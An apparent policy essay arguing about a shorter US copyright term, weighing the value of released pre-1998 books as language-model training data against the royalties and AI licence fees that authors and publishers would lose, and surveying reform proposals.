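A shorter term would free many millions of books that nobody has scanned, and the public domain already contains some unscanned books. *The Public Interest Corpus Releases Principles and Goals* (Price, 2025) quotes an estimate of 162 million books ever produced. HathiTrust's 11.4 million are about 7% of that, and Google's 40 million scans are about a quarter. *Final Report Available* (DrWebDomain, 2026) describes a pilot in which five US universities sent books from before 1964 about bees or Puerto Rico to Google for scanning, and the scans then went to HathiTrust.

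Even when a scan exists, a contract may limit what a library can do with it. Google paid for most library scanning and attached conditions to the copies it gave back. HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* lists 6,649,535 public domain volumes as of February 2019, of which only 814,045 (12%) were scanned by someone other than Google. Researchers can request the Google scans in bulk only if their institution has signed an agreement with Google, as 40 have. They may use the files for scholarly research but not commercially, and may not repost them online or share them with anyone else.

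These limits apply to books whose copyright has already ended, so a shorter term would not remove them. If 12% of the newly released books were free of Google's conditions, dataset builders could share about 700,000 of the 5.7 million volumes that a 28-year term would release. The real number is probably much lower, since Schmidt found that scanners other than Google contributed significant numbers of books only from before 1922.

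Ordinary readers would do better, because HathiTrust could show them every released book in full and let them download Google's scans one page at a time, though its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) forbids them to automate the downloads. HathiTrust restricts the scans but not text transcribed from them, so a volunteer could type out the 1970 novel and publish it, but nobody will do that for millions of books.

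Google's European contracts contain a similar obstacle. Open Future and the Information Law and Policy Lab report in *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* that the contracts reserve commercial use of the scans to Google for a set period. They argue that this gives Google a considerable advantage in training AI on public domain books.

Google can choose to relax its conditions. Newsday reports that Google worked with Harvard to retrieve the public domain volumes that became Harvard's dataset. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* (2026) recommends that libraries coordinate their dealings with companies like Google, whose terms have sometimes restricted library services more than necessary. In August 2026, HathiTrust, Northeastern University Library and Authors Alliance announced a five-year, $5 million Mellon Foundation grant to provide AI access to HathiTrust's books for noncommercial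 purposes only.

Without Google's agreement, somebody would have to scan the books again. At Google's estimated cost of $16 each, rescanning 5.7 million volumes would cost about $91 million, or 18 times the Mellon grant.

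## What the released books would add to a language model

Rescanning the books that a 28-year term would release might cost about $91 million. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a model would learn from these books that it could not learn elsewhere. Developers have already trained on out-of-copyright books, and two studies have tried to measure the value of books still in copyright. The results suggest much greater benefits for some kinds of book and developer than for others.

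### The open book collections

Institutional Books 1.0, Harvard's release of almost a million volumes, consists mostly of old books. More than half of the volumes that Cargnelutti and colleagues could date in the underlying collection were published between 1880 and 1910. English makes up 44% of the text, German 17% and French 14%. A language detector found 379 languages, but only 45 had more than 100 million tokens. Language and literature is the largest subject, with 24% of the volumes, followed by law, religion and philosophy, and science, while technology accounts for less than 2%.

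Two automatic measures of scan quality averaged about 88 out of 100. Ordinary prose mostly came out well, but tables, graphs and sheet music did not. The release includes volumes listed as public domain only in the US, so some may still be under copyright in other countries. Harvard Law School reports more than 45,000 downloads.

In September 2026 the same Harvard group and Boston Public Library added old newspapers. English (2026) reports 1,473,635 scans and over 16 billion tokens in *Historical newspapers dataset released*. According to Digital Commonwealth's *Historical Newspapers Dataset Released*, newspapers are harder to convert to text than books, partly because of their dense columns and decorative typefaces. This collection also stops at 1930.

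*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader collection of two trillion tokens, all out of copyright or under open licences. One of its six parts consists of books and periodicals, mainly in 13 European languages, and includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive. Where no established library had vouched for a work's copyright status, the team applied its own rules, based on the author's lifespan and the work's date. It also built a language model to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages this model may rewrite the text instead of correcting it, so a little of the prose in the older works may be model-generated.

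Kandpal, Lester and colleagues built the Common Pile, a mostly English dataset, from 30 sources, four of which supply public domain books (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). They used it to train two models called Comma. The table tracks those four sources, and one source of recent books, from collection to the training of the first Comma model.

| Source | Collected | Left after filtering | Passes in training | Share of training text |
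| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HathiTrust books from before 1929 | 73.8 GB | 46.3 GB | 1 | 1.2% |
| Library of Congress | 47.8 GB | 35.6 GB | a quarter | 0.2% |
| Project Gutenberg | 26.2 GB | 20.1 GB | 1 | 0.5% |
| Biodiversity Heritage Library | 96 GB | 35 GB | a quarter | 0.2% |
| Recent open-access books | 12.5 GB | 12 GB | 6 | 1.8% |

The filters for garbled, toxic and non-English text removed 44% of the material from the four public domain sources. The team trained a small model on each of the larger sources alone and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well on standard tests. The old books made up about 2% of the training text, and the team left them out of the final stage of training, which it reserved for its best sources. The open-access books, which are recent scholarly works that their publishers let anyone share, had less than a tenth as much text available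 but made up almost as large a share of the training text overall and 16% of the final stage.

This suggests that century-old books may not improve a model much. It is weaker evidence against books in general, since the open-access titles are books too. The tests mostly cover modern science, common sense and everyday knowledge, which a book from 1985 is more likely to contain than one from 1885. If that explains the difference, the books that a shorter term would release should improve a model more per page than those already in the public domain. Kandpal and colleagues did not test this, because they had few books from the years in between.

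### How models trained on open text perform

Each Comma model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kandpal and colleagues compared them with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text. In the table, MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short computer programs.

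| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
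| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

The shorter Comma run had the highest average of the six models trained on a trillion tokens, but only because of its programming scores. Without the two coding tests, its average is 58.9, slightly behind four of the other five models, which score between 59.7 and 59.9. It does worst on tests of everyday situations. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag scores depend on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Cookery books, repair manuals and gardening guides from the 1950s to the 1990s might fill some of that gap, though this is a guess.

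The rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3, from 2025, shows how much a bigger training budget can add, but there was not enough open text for a budget that large. For the longer Comma run, the team repeated its mixture, passing over some sources up to 16 times. It expects diminishing returns from that much repetition. More good-quality open text would help, whether or not it came from books.

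The team also compared the text more directly by training small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. Models trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of unlicensed web pages, averaged 43.7, higher than those trained on two open datasets, the filtered Common Pile (40.8) and Common Corpus (37.6), which has much less English.

Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, nearly the same as the 0.799 of Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing would score 0.5, neither model did well: it scored 0.526 and Gemma scored 0.594.

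These results are good evidence that a developer can build a respectable small model from open text alone, but weak evidence about books, because public domain books made up so little of Comma's training. One variant run suggests that a larger share of books would do little harm. Pre-1929 books made up 19% of the first third of its training, and the finished model averaged 53.5, compared with 53.8 for a similar run with the usual mixture.

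### Experiments with books still under copyright

Books3 is a collection of about 196,000 pirated ebooks that a programmer packaged for training language models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tried to measure what models had gained from it. They drew up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. They hid one name in each passage and asked a model to fill it in. People score 0% on similar tasks because the passage alone doesn't give them enough information to identify the name.

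Jia and Nagaraj used year of publication to test whether Books3 makes models more accurate about the books it contains. Directly comparing books inside and outside the collection would mislead, because a famous book is more likely both to be in it and to be quoted all over the web. Books3 has many books from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. If models are unusually accurate about books from the heavily pirated years, Books3 is a likely cause.

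Jia and Nagaraj estimated that a book's inclusion raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by 2.8 percentage points, or 23% of its average score of about 12%. Relative to their own average scores, GPT-4o gained 21%, and Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a large Llama model gained 7% to 9%. A small Llama model showed no measurable gain. The effect was larger for books with few reviews on the website Goodreads and negative for the most reviewed books, which they call puzzling.

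The result for little-known books matters most here. A model can learn about a bestseller from summaries and reviews, but an out-of-print local history may be the only source for much of what it contains. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that filling in names detects memorisation and shows "almost nothing" about whether a model summarises, translates or follows instructions well. He is right about general ability, but somebody who asks a model about the people in that local history wants it to remember their names.

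Using publication years is also open to question, because a book from 2022 has had less time to be quoted online than one from 2013. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for popularity, but that may not remove the whole difference. Almost 80% of Books3 dates from 2000 to 2019, so a 28-year term would not yet have released those books.

A Norwegian experiment measured broader abilities. Publishers and other rights holders had asked the government for compensation if developers trained on their work, and the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out what the work contributed. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) built one dataset of 40 billion words without the protected books and newspapers, and another of 82 billion words with them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each, for the same number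 of steps, and tested both on 28 tasks in Norwegian. They then further trained the model built without protected text on one kind of protected text at a time.

| Protected text added | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| All books and newspapers, from the start | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers, afterwards | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only, afterwards | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only, afterwards | +3.22% |
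| Fiction only, afterwards | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone helped about twice as much as nonfiction books, with fewer words. Even the gain from nonfiction is uncertain. None of the 17 models in the study was a control trained for the extra steps on open text, so some of the 3.22% may come from the additional training rather than the books. The first row has a different problem, because the larger dataset also contained more foreign text, which the team added to keep the language balance the same.

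The fiction result weakens the case that forgotten novels would improve a chatbot, but the loss was small, and the model trained on fiction wrote more varied text than the others. None of the tasks tested storytelling or understanding of plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for tests that would. These abilities matter to users. Langlais and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which over 30% of requests were for creative writing such as stories, role-play or poems.

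Protected text made very little difference when the Norwegian team started from Mistral 7B, a finished model trained mainly on English, instead of training from scratch. Mistral may already have learned most of what the books could add, or its makers may have trained it on similar material. Further training on instructions also narrowed the gap between models trained with and without protected text. So the benefit was clearest for a developer training a model from scratch. The library has digitised almost every Norwegian book, so its collection mixes recent titles with forgotten ones, and the study does not measure the forgotten ones separately.

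### Old facts and old prejudices

In 2018 the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that the risk of lawsuits pushes AI developers towards text that is easy to get and legally safe, even when it is biased. One of her examples was public domain books. Those in the public domain because of their age then dated from before 1923, when published authors were richer, whiter and more Western than they are now. She proposed fair use as the remedy, but the same argument supports a shorter copyright term.

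Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users of Harvard's collection about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the books. Langlais and colleagues built a classifier to find harmful passages in old texts so that they could filter them out. The facts are dated too. A medical textbook from 1900 doesn't mention antibiotics, and an atlas from that year shows Austria-Hungary.

The worry is much weaker for models trained on a mixture of sources. Old books supplied about 2% of Comma's training text, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Unlicensed web text is also biased. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that younger men write a disproportionate share of it, and Langlais and colleagues cite research that found hate speech and racial and gender bias in web archives. Levendowski's argument applies best to models trained mainly on books and to abilities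 that depend on book-length prose, because so much of the openly available prose of that length is a century old.

The table gives estimates of how each term would change the age of the free books, based on the library dates from the previous section. It leaves out books that are already free for reasons other than age, such as a missed renewal.

| Term from publication | Newest free books in 2026 | Share of free books from after 1930 | Middle year of the free books |
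| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 years | 1930 | none | before 1923 |
| 75 years | 1950 | 29% | before 1923 |
| 56 years | 1969 | 50% | about 1930 |
| 28 years | 1997 | 70% | about 1963 |
| 14 years | 2011 | about 75% | late 1960s |

A 75-year term would barely help. A 56-year term would release books covering antibiotics and the end of most European empires, but the newest psychiatry textbooks among them would still classify homosexuality as a mental disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association stopped doing in 1973. A 28-year term would also give developers the books of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, in which many authors argued against the older views.

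Even under a 14-year term, about half of the free books would date from before 1970, because libraries hold so many old ones. But a developer with catalogue dates could train only on books from after 1970, if enough of them were free. Of the terms in the table, 28 years is the longest that would free large numbers of them. No term would solve the problem completely, because the newest free books would always be as old as the term is long. Developers would still need filters and recent text from other sources.

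### How much the books matter, and to whom

Books are a small part of what large developers train on. Langlais and colleagues report that the leading publicly documented models of 2025 used 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The 1.4 trillion tokens that a 28-year term might free from HathiTrust would be 4% to 10% of that. A large developer might still want these books, since developers often train on their best sources several times, but it can already buy and scan most of them.

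Books from before 1998 don't cover later events, but this is a minor limitation because developers can get news from the web and recent science from open-access papers. Books are more useful for their length. More than 629,000 of Harvard's volumes exceed 100,000 tokens, and Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest using them to train and test models on long documents.

For developers who use only open text, the released books would be a large addition. At the ratio of tokens to gigabytes in the Comma training run, the filtered Common Pile comes to about 0.46 trillion tokens. The released books would hold three times as much before filtering. If filters removed 44% of that, as they did with the older books, about 0.8 trillion tokens would remain. With that much text, a team could avoid much of the repetition that the longer Comma run needed. If Google kept its conditions on the scans, however, libraries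 could share at most about 0.17 trillion tokens, before filtering.

Smaller languages could gain proportionally even more, because so little of the web's text is in them. In the Norwegian study, the protected books contained 18 billion words, equal to 45% of the entire dataset without protected text, even though that dataset also included English, other Nordic languages and code. Even for German, *The German Commons* (2025) gathered only 154 billion tokens of openly licensed text, about 1% of what the smallest of those leading 2025 models used. Cargnelutti and colleagues note that a few million tokens can make an important difference for languages with very little digital text, and Harvard's books contain more than a million tokens in each of 230 languages. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* names Scottish Gaelic and Ukrainian among the languages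 that could benefit.

A shorter US term would free Norwegian books only in the US, however, so the National Library in Oslo would need a change in Norwegian law before it could publish its scans. Its experience also shows that texts used by permission can be withdrawn, which could not happen once their copyright had ended. The team had planned to release the dataset without protected books, assembled from open text and material that rights holders had agreed to share. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a new interpretation of the agreements, and the team had to drop about a billion words of newspapers.

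The dated facts and attitudes in old books are useful to historians. A model trained only on text from before a chosen year, such as TypewriterLM or talkie-1930, can show how people wrote and what they took for granted at the time. To build a similar model of 1961, when the Berlin Wall went up, researchers would need large amounts of text from the 1940s and 1950s. They could not publish most of it, so other historians could not check the model's training text.

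## What authors and publishers would lose

When a shorter term puts a book in the public domain, the owner can no longer charge for it. Most owners would lose little, because most old books earn little or nothing, but a few would lose a great deal. Economists usually measure the loss from the point of view of an author who is deciding whether to write and must weigh money soon against money decades away.

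### What the later years of a copyright are worth

At 7% interest, $1 grows to $7.61 in 30 years, so a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 13 cents now. Economists call the 13 cents its present value. A book's earnings also tend to shrink. Suppose they fall by a share d each year, and that r is the discount rate, the yearly return the author could get elsewhere. In present value, each year's earnings are then worth a fixed fraction q of the previous year's:

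q = (1 − d) / (1 + r)

If the first year of copyright is worth A and each later year is worth q times the year before, the first T years are worth A(1 − q^T)/(1 − q) in total. A perpetual copyright would be worth A/(1 − q), so a term of T years captures 1 − q^T of that value. The table gives this share at a discount rate of 7%.

| Term | Steady earnings | Earnings fall 5% a year | Earnings fall 10% a year |
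| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 61% | 81% | 91% |
| 28 years | 85% | 96% | 99% |
| 56 years | 98% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 95 years | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The discount rate matters mostly for books that sell steadily. At a 5% rate, a 28-year term captures 74% of the value of steady earnings, but 99% of the value of earnings that fall by 10% a year.

The rate of decline is harder to estimate. Dourado's *Copyright reform and the incentive to create* describes it as a half-life, the time yearly earnings take to halve. If earnings fall by 10% a year, the half-life is under seven years, and if they fall by 5%, it is about thirteen and a half years.

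In *Indefinitely Renewable Copyright*, Landes and Posner (2003) used US renewal records to estimate how fast copyrights lose value, reasoning that owners renew only those that still have some value after 28 years. They found an average decline of 8.3% a year, but their records also cover music and artwork, and about 80% of the "books" are pamphlets. If owners renewed about 30% of book copyrights, as the better estimates suggest, the same method gives a decline of 4.3% a year, and a 28-year term captures about 96% of the value. The method is crude because it only distinguishes works that were worth a renewal fee from works that were not.

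### The economists' brief in Eldred

Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, applied this reasoning to the 1998 extension in a brief supporting the losing plaintiffs in *Eldred*. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002), uses the example of an author who lives for 30 years after writing a book. Royalties would last 80 years under life plus 50, and 100 years under life plus 70. The economists assumed that the book earns the same amount every year, which favours the extension.

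At a discount rate of 7%, $1 a year for 80 years is worth $14.22 today. Extending the term to 100 years adds less than 5 cents, or 0.33%. The extension adds 1.28% at a discount rate of 5% and 0.04% at 10%. If earnings also fell by 10% a year, it would add only about one part in a million at the 7% rate. By 1998, longer terms could add hardly any value, since even a perpetual copyright is worth only 0.12% more than a 100-year one at 7%.

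These percentages cover the 81st to 100th years of a copyright, so they don't measure the value of the 29th. Cutting the term to 28 years would cost the owner of a book that sells steadily 15% of the copyright's value, about 45 times as much as the extension added.

Akerlof and colleagues treated old books separately. Extending copyright on books already written could not encourage anyone to write them, but it would harm readers immediately. At a 7% annual discount rate, a loss to readers today counts for 224 times as much as the same loss 80 years from now. The same reasoning supports shortening the copyright on existing books, because readers would benefit immediately and those books are already written. But a footnote in the brief raises a difficulty. If authors come to expect that Congress may shorten terms retroactively, they will have less trust in the term it promises for their next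 book.

Under a retroactive cut, an author whose book came out 28 years ago would have no reason to discount the loss of next year's royalties by 28 years. The table shows how much an author who earned $10,000 from a book in its first year would lose if the term fell from 95 years to 28.

| Yearly royalties | Loss, valued at publication | The same loss, valued 28 years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
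| Steady | $21,300 | $141,000 |
| Fall 5% a year | $3,000 | $19,800 |
| Fall 10% a year | $460 | $3,100 |

Only the middle column matters for the decision to write. Authors' complaints about a retroactive cut concern the last column, and the economists' argument about incentives doesn't answer those complaints.

Publishers would probably lose less on each copy than authors, who would earn nothing from any edition. Liebowitz found a price gap of about a typical royalty for old bestsellers. If competition lowers the price by only that much, the original publisher would keep roughly its old margin on each copy it sells, though rivals would take some of the sales.

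### Whether a longer term brings more books

Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh In on Copyright*, object that a small rise in authors' pay could have a large effect. If many people are just short of the point at which writing pays, a tiny increase could bring in many new books. Readers would get those books immediately, even though the extra pay arrives decades later, so the benefit to readers needs no heavy discounting. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, which measures how much output responds to pay. With an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in pay produces 1% more books. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that economists don't know the elasticity, and that the brief ignored it.

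Their logic is sound, but it depends on many would-be authors being in nearly the same position. An increase of 0.33% is worth $33 to someone who expects to earn $10,000 from a book, and few authors can predict their earnings to within thousands of dollars.

In *Forever Minus a Day?*, Pollock (2009) used the elasticity to estimate the best copyright term for society at about 15 years. A longer term pays authors more, which leads to new books, but it also restricts the use of every book still under copyright. At the best term, the gain from the new books that an extra year would bring equals the loss to readers from that year.

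In a talk on the work, Pollock (2008) assumed by default a discount rate of 6% and a 5% annual loss in a work's value, a figure based on British data for recordings and books. He also assumed that society loses 12.5% of a work's potential value while the copyright lasts, and that sales are so unequal that a book only just worth writing has about 13% of the value of an average one. He argued for an elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5 but knew of almost no relevant data.

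When he varied the discount rate, the decay rate and the cost to society together, his estimate of the best term ranged from 6.5 to 51.8 years. When he treated his ranges as probabilities, there was a 99% chance that the best term was under 38 years and a 99.9% chance that it was under 50. These percentages reflect only his uncertainty about the inputs, and they mean little if the true values lie outside his ranges.

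His formula can also test the objection about elasticity. The table shows how strong authors' response to pay would have to be for each term to be the best one, with his other default values unchanged.

| Term | Elasticity at which it would be best |
| --- | --- |
| 14 years | about 0.9 |
| 28 years | about 2.5 |
| 56 years | more than 10 |
| 95 years | more than 100 |

An elasticity of 2.5 is high but conceivable. An elasticity of 100 is implausible, because it would mean that a 1% pay rise doubled the number of books. On these assumptions, uncertainty about the elasticity could justify a term of 28 years instead of 15, but not the present term.

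Pollock's estimate of 15 years leaves out the reuse of old works in new ones, which would favour a shorter term, and the money publishers spend on a book after it comes out, which would favour a longer one. AI training is a kind of reuse, so the estimate excludes the value of books as training text. He also compared only the long-run results of different terms, so the estimate doesn't cover the losses that a sudden retroactive cut would cause.

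Direct evidence on whether copyright produces more work is scarce, and the best comes from opera. In *Copyrights and Creativity*, Giorcelli and Moser (2020) used the timing of Napoleon's victories, which led some Italian states to adopt copyright when others had none. The states that adopted it went on to produce significantly more new operas, and better ones, judged by their immediate and lasting success.

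This is good evidence against abolishing copyright for books as well as operas, since novelists and composers both need some way to stop others from using their work without paying. But the study compares some copyright with none. French law at the time protected a work for the author's life plus ten years, far less than today's term, so the study can't show whether protection in the 29th year, or the 90th, leads to more new work. Opera also had unusually few buyers, the theatres, and a composer could hope to collect from each of them.

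### The few books that keep earning

Average sales figures for books are misleading because a few bestsellers bring in a large share of the revenue. Liebowitz and Margolis note that US publishers brought out about 25,000 new hardcover trade titles in 1986, and that adult hardcovers and book clubs together took in about $1.7 billion. The 124 leading bestsellers of the following year sold some 35 million copies. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that these bestsellers would account for nearly $1 billion at the average hardcover price of $32. At $17, the average price of a novel, they would account for about a third of the market.

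Successful books also last longer. In the 1980s, Liebowitz sampled 236 titles from the 1920s, including bestsellers and other books covered by a leading review digest. After 58 years, 54% of the bestsellers and 33% of the others were still in print. Survival varied by subject, with 68% of the academic books lasting, compared with 36% of the fiction and 6% of the travel books.

Landes and Posner cite a much lower survival rate from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Of 10,027 books published in the US in 1930, only 174, or 1.7%, were in print in 2001. Lessig's books were 13 years older when he checked, but the rates probably differ mainly because he counted every book, while Liebowitz sampled books that had attracted attention. Together, the results suggest that a rate of decline based on ordinary books is wrong for the books that earn most of the money. But even a book that stays in print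 can earn much less over time. A bestseller that sold 200,000 copies in 1925 might sell a few hundred a year by 1983.

In an invented example, 98 of 100 novels each earn royalties of $2,000 in their first year, falling by 10% a year, and the other two each earn $50,000 every year forever. Discounted at 7% a year, the royalties from all 100 are worth about $2.58 million at publication. A 28-year term would reduce that value by 8.7%, and the two steady sellers would account for 96% of the loss. Each of the other novels would lose less than 1% of its value.

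An author who doesn't know in advance which kind of novel theirs will be should therefore expect to lose 8.7%, not 1%. That loss probably wouldn't stop anyone from writing. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves suggest that bestselling authors may earn far more than they could in any other job, which would mean copyright lasts longer than necessary for most of the market. They add that nobody can tell without data on those authors' incomes.

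Some books sell well decades after publication. John Williams's novel *Stoner* came out in 1965, sold poorly, and became a bestseller in Europe only after 2010, when Williams had been dead for more than 15 years. Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, published in 1985, returned to the bestseller lists after a television adaptation in 2017. A 28-year term would have ended its copyright at the end of 2013, and Atwood would have had no right to royalties on the American sales that followed the series. A formula that assumes steadily falling earnings leaves out such cases, though they are too rare and too distant to affect many decisions to write.

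### Who looks after an old book

Landes and Posner extend the argument that publishers neglect books anyone may copy. They imagine a publisher that tries to revive forgotten novelists and has a 20% chance of success with each, so it must publish five, on average, to find one that sells. If each edition costs $10,000, for example, the successful one must bring in $50,000 before the publisher makes any profit. Rivals can wait to see which novelist sells and then publish their own editions without paying for the other four.

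The same problem affects editions that are expensive to produce. If a publisher pays a scholar to correct and annotate an old text, reviewers may use the notes to explain why the book is worth reading, and readers may then buy the cheapest edition without the notes. Landes and Posner conclude that valuable works may need an owner long after their creation, and more broadly they propose a copyright that owners can keep renewing.

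Akerlof and colleagues answered part of the concern that competition would deter publishers from investing in books after copyright expires. A translator gets a separate copyright in a new translation, and trademark law protects a publisher's investment in a brand. *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?* (Flynn, Giblin and Petitjean, 2019) addresses the concern more directly. In its comparison of library ebooks, competition did not seem to deter publishers.

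Liebowitz, by contrast, found that copyrighted bestsellers sold about four times as much as public domain ones, which he attributes partly to what publishers spend on a book after publication. According to Nova Southeastern University's *The Public Domain Does Not Increase Book Sales*, he compared top-ten bestsellers from 1895 to 1922 with those from 1923 to 1950, so the copyrighted books were about 28 years younger on average. If a book's sales fall by 5% a year, that age difference alone could produce a fourfold gap, so the finding depends heavily on how well the study allows for age. Sales of books that have already lasted this long probably fall more slowly, in which case copyright could account for more of the gap.

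Upkeep may therefore be a good reason to give a few famous books longer copyright terms. That reason hardly applies to the books that a dataset builder can't get permission to use, because nobody is spending money on the upkeep of orphaned books, and most owners of out-of-print books have stopped spending money on theirs.

### Licence fees from AI companies

Until recently, an out-of-print book was very unlikely to earn anything again unless somebody reissued or filmed it. AI companies have changed that by paying for text. In 2024 HarperCollins agreed to license some of its older nonfiction to an AI company, reportedly Microsoft, if the authors consented. The offer was $5,000 a title for three years, split equally between author and publisher. In the same year Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft worth an initial $10 million but gave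 no price per book. The Bartz settlement paid about $3,100 per book, but as compensation for piracy, not as a licence fee.

A $2,500 payment to an author in year 30 is worth $328 at publication. The table adds this payment to the formula for two books whose royalties fall by 10% a year, and shows the share of each book's total value that a 28-year term would remove. The last column assumes that a developer makes the payment every three years, starting in year 30.

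| Royalties in the first year | No AI fee | One fee of $2,500 in year 30 | A fee of $2,500 every three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| $1,000 | 0.8% | 6.0% | 24% |

A single AI training fee makes little difference to what the better-selling book earns, but it is a large part of what the slower-selling book's copyright will earn after its first few years. In year 28, all future royalties on the slower-selling book are worth about $310, while a fee due two years later is worth about $2,180. The common claim that old copyrights are worth almost nothing does not account for AI developers, who want text whether or not readers do.

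The last column probably overstates authors' fees, though. HarperCollins offered only selected nonfiction, and a developer that has already trained on a book may not pay for it again. The fees also depend on the law. If Alsup was right, a developer needs no licence for a book it has bought and scanned. It might still pay for clean files or to avoid a lawsuit, but not much if the book is easy to find second-hand. If Chhabria's view prevails, old copyrights will be worth more.

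When a developer would have paid for a book, a shorter term would partly transfer money from the author to the developer. If the fee would have been $2,500, ending the copyright saves the developer $2,500 and the author loses the same amount, so the public gains only if others can use the book too. The gain is clearer when no deal would have been made. Nobody can collect a fee for an orphaned book, and a university that can't afford $5,000 a title will leave the books out of its dataset.

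### Consent, payment and competition

In 2023 the Authors Guild published an open letter, signed by thousands of writers, that asked AI companies to get permission before using books and to pay for them. A shorter term would remove the need for permission to use older books, including those by living authors who object to AI and would refuse at any price. Supporters of a shorter term can reply that an author's control always ends eventually, and that nobody is available to give or refuse permission for an orphaned book. This reply works well for new books, whose authors would know the rule when they published, but it is weaker for a retroactive cut, because an author who published in 1995 did so under a law that protected books for the author's lifetime and beyond.

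The letter's other demand is payment, which authors dispute with publishers as well as AI companies. The Guild objected that half of the fee was far too much for HarperCollins to keep. Some academics complained that Taylor & Francis had not consulted them about its deal with Microsoft. A shorter term would end such disputes over books that had left copyright, because neither authors nor publishers would be paid for them. Many scholars might not mind, since they earn little from their books and mainly want people to read them, but a freelance writer of popular history would have more reason to object.

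Writers also fear competition from machine-written books. In September 2023 Amazon limited people to self-publishing three new titles a day, which suggests how fast some were producing them. A shorter term would give the makers of such books more free text for training models. The extra text would probably matter less than it sounds, since large developers already train on in-copyright books, and training on protected fiction slightly lowered a model's scores in the Norwegian experiment.

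The worry is more serious for writers of long-running series. When the copyright in a book ends, other people may use its characters. Lee Child published his first Jack Reacher novel in 1997, so a retroactive 28-year term would already allow anyone in the US to write new stories about Reacher as he appears in that book. Traits introduced in later novels would stay protected. Imitations were limited when a passable thriller took months to write, but a language model can now produce one in an afternoon. Landes and Posner feared that unlimited use would make the public tire of a character like Mickey Mouse, though they did not want to press the point, since Shakespeare's work has survived extensive reuse. Their fear is more plausible now that imitations are so quick to produce. Trademark law might stop some imitators from using Reacher's name on a cover.

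These objections are stronger because so many of the affected authors are alive. A writer who publishes a book at 35 is 63 when a 28-year copyright ends, and may rely on old titles for part of their retirement income. With a 56-year term, the same writer would be 91, and most of the losses would fall on heirs and publishers. The longer term would also preserve 98% of the value of a steady seller instead of 85%, but it would release only about a third as many of HathiTrust's volumes today.

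## Ways to shorten the term, and the treaties that limit them

Most of the money authors would lose under a shorter term comes from the few books that keep selling. Many reformers would therefore let owners keep a copyright by filing a form or paying a small fee, and the copyright would end only if nobody did so. An orphaned book has nobody to file for it, so it would enter the public domain at the first deadline.

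### Proposals for ending copyright sooner

A flat term needs no filing and is the easiest rule for a library with millions of scans to apply. But a flat 28-year term would have put *The Handmaid's Tale* in the public domain on the same day as every forgotten novel of 1985.

*Notice Failures Arising from Duration Rules* (Samuelson, 2016) suggests a first term of 25 years that owners could renew once or perhaps twice, for a maximum of 50 or 75 years. Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that renewal need not be a burden now that owners could do it online. Under the old US rule, owners renewed the copyrights in about two-thirds of films and musical works, according to notes from the *29th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Spring Symposium* (2026). The notes give a rate of 7% for books, an old estimate that better counts have raised to about 30%.

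The best-known bill of this kind is the Public Domain Enhancement Act, which Reps. Zoe Lofgren and John Doolittle announced in *Movement to Reclaim Public Domain Wins Congressional Support* (2003). It would have ended the copyright in an American work fifty years after publication unless the owner paid $1 and filed a form naming the copyright holder. Three library associations backed the bill because the payments would have created a single database of the old works still under copyright. The 2003 bill got no further than a House subcommittee, according to wtfvote.us' *Public Domain Enhancement Act* (2003). Lofgren tried again in 2005 with a version that required another fee every ten years after the first. The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed that version in *Public Domain Enhancement Act (HR 2408)*, but warned that all-or-nothing formalities create hardship cases.

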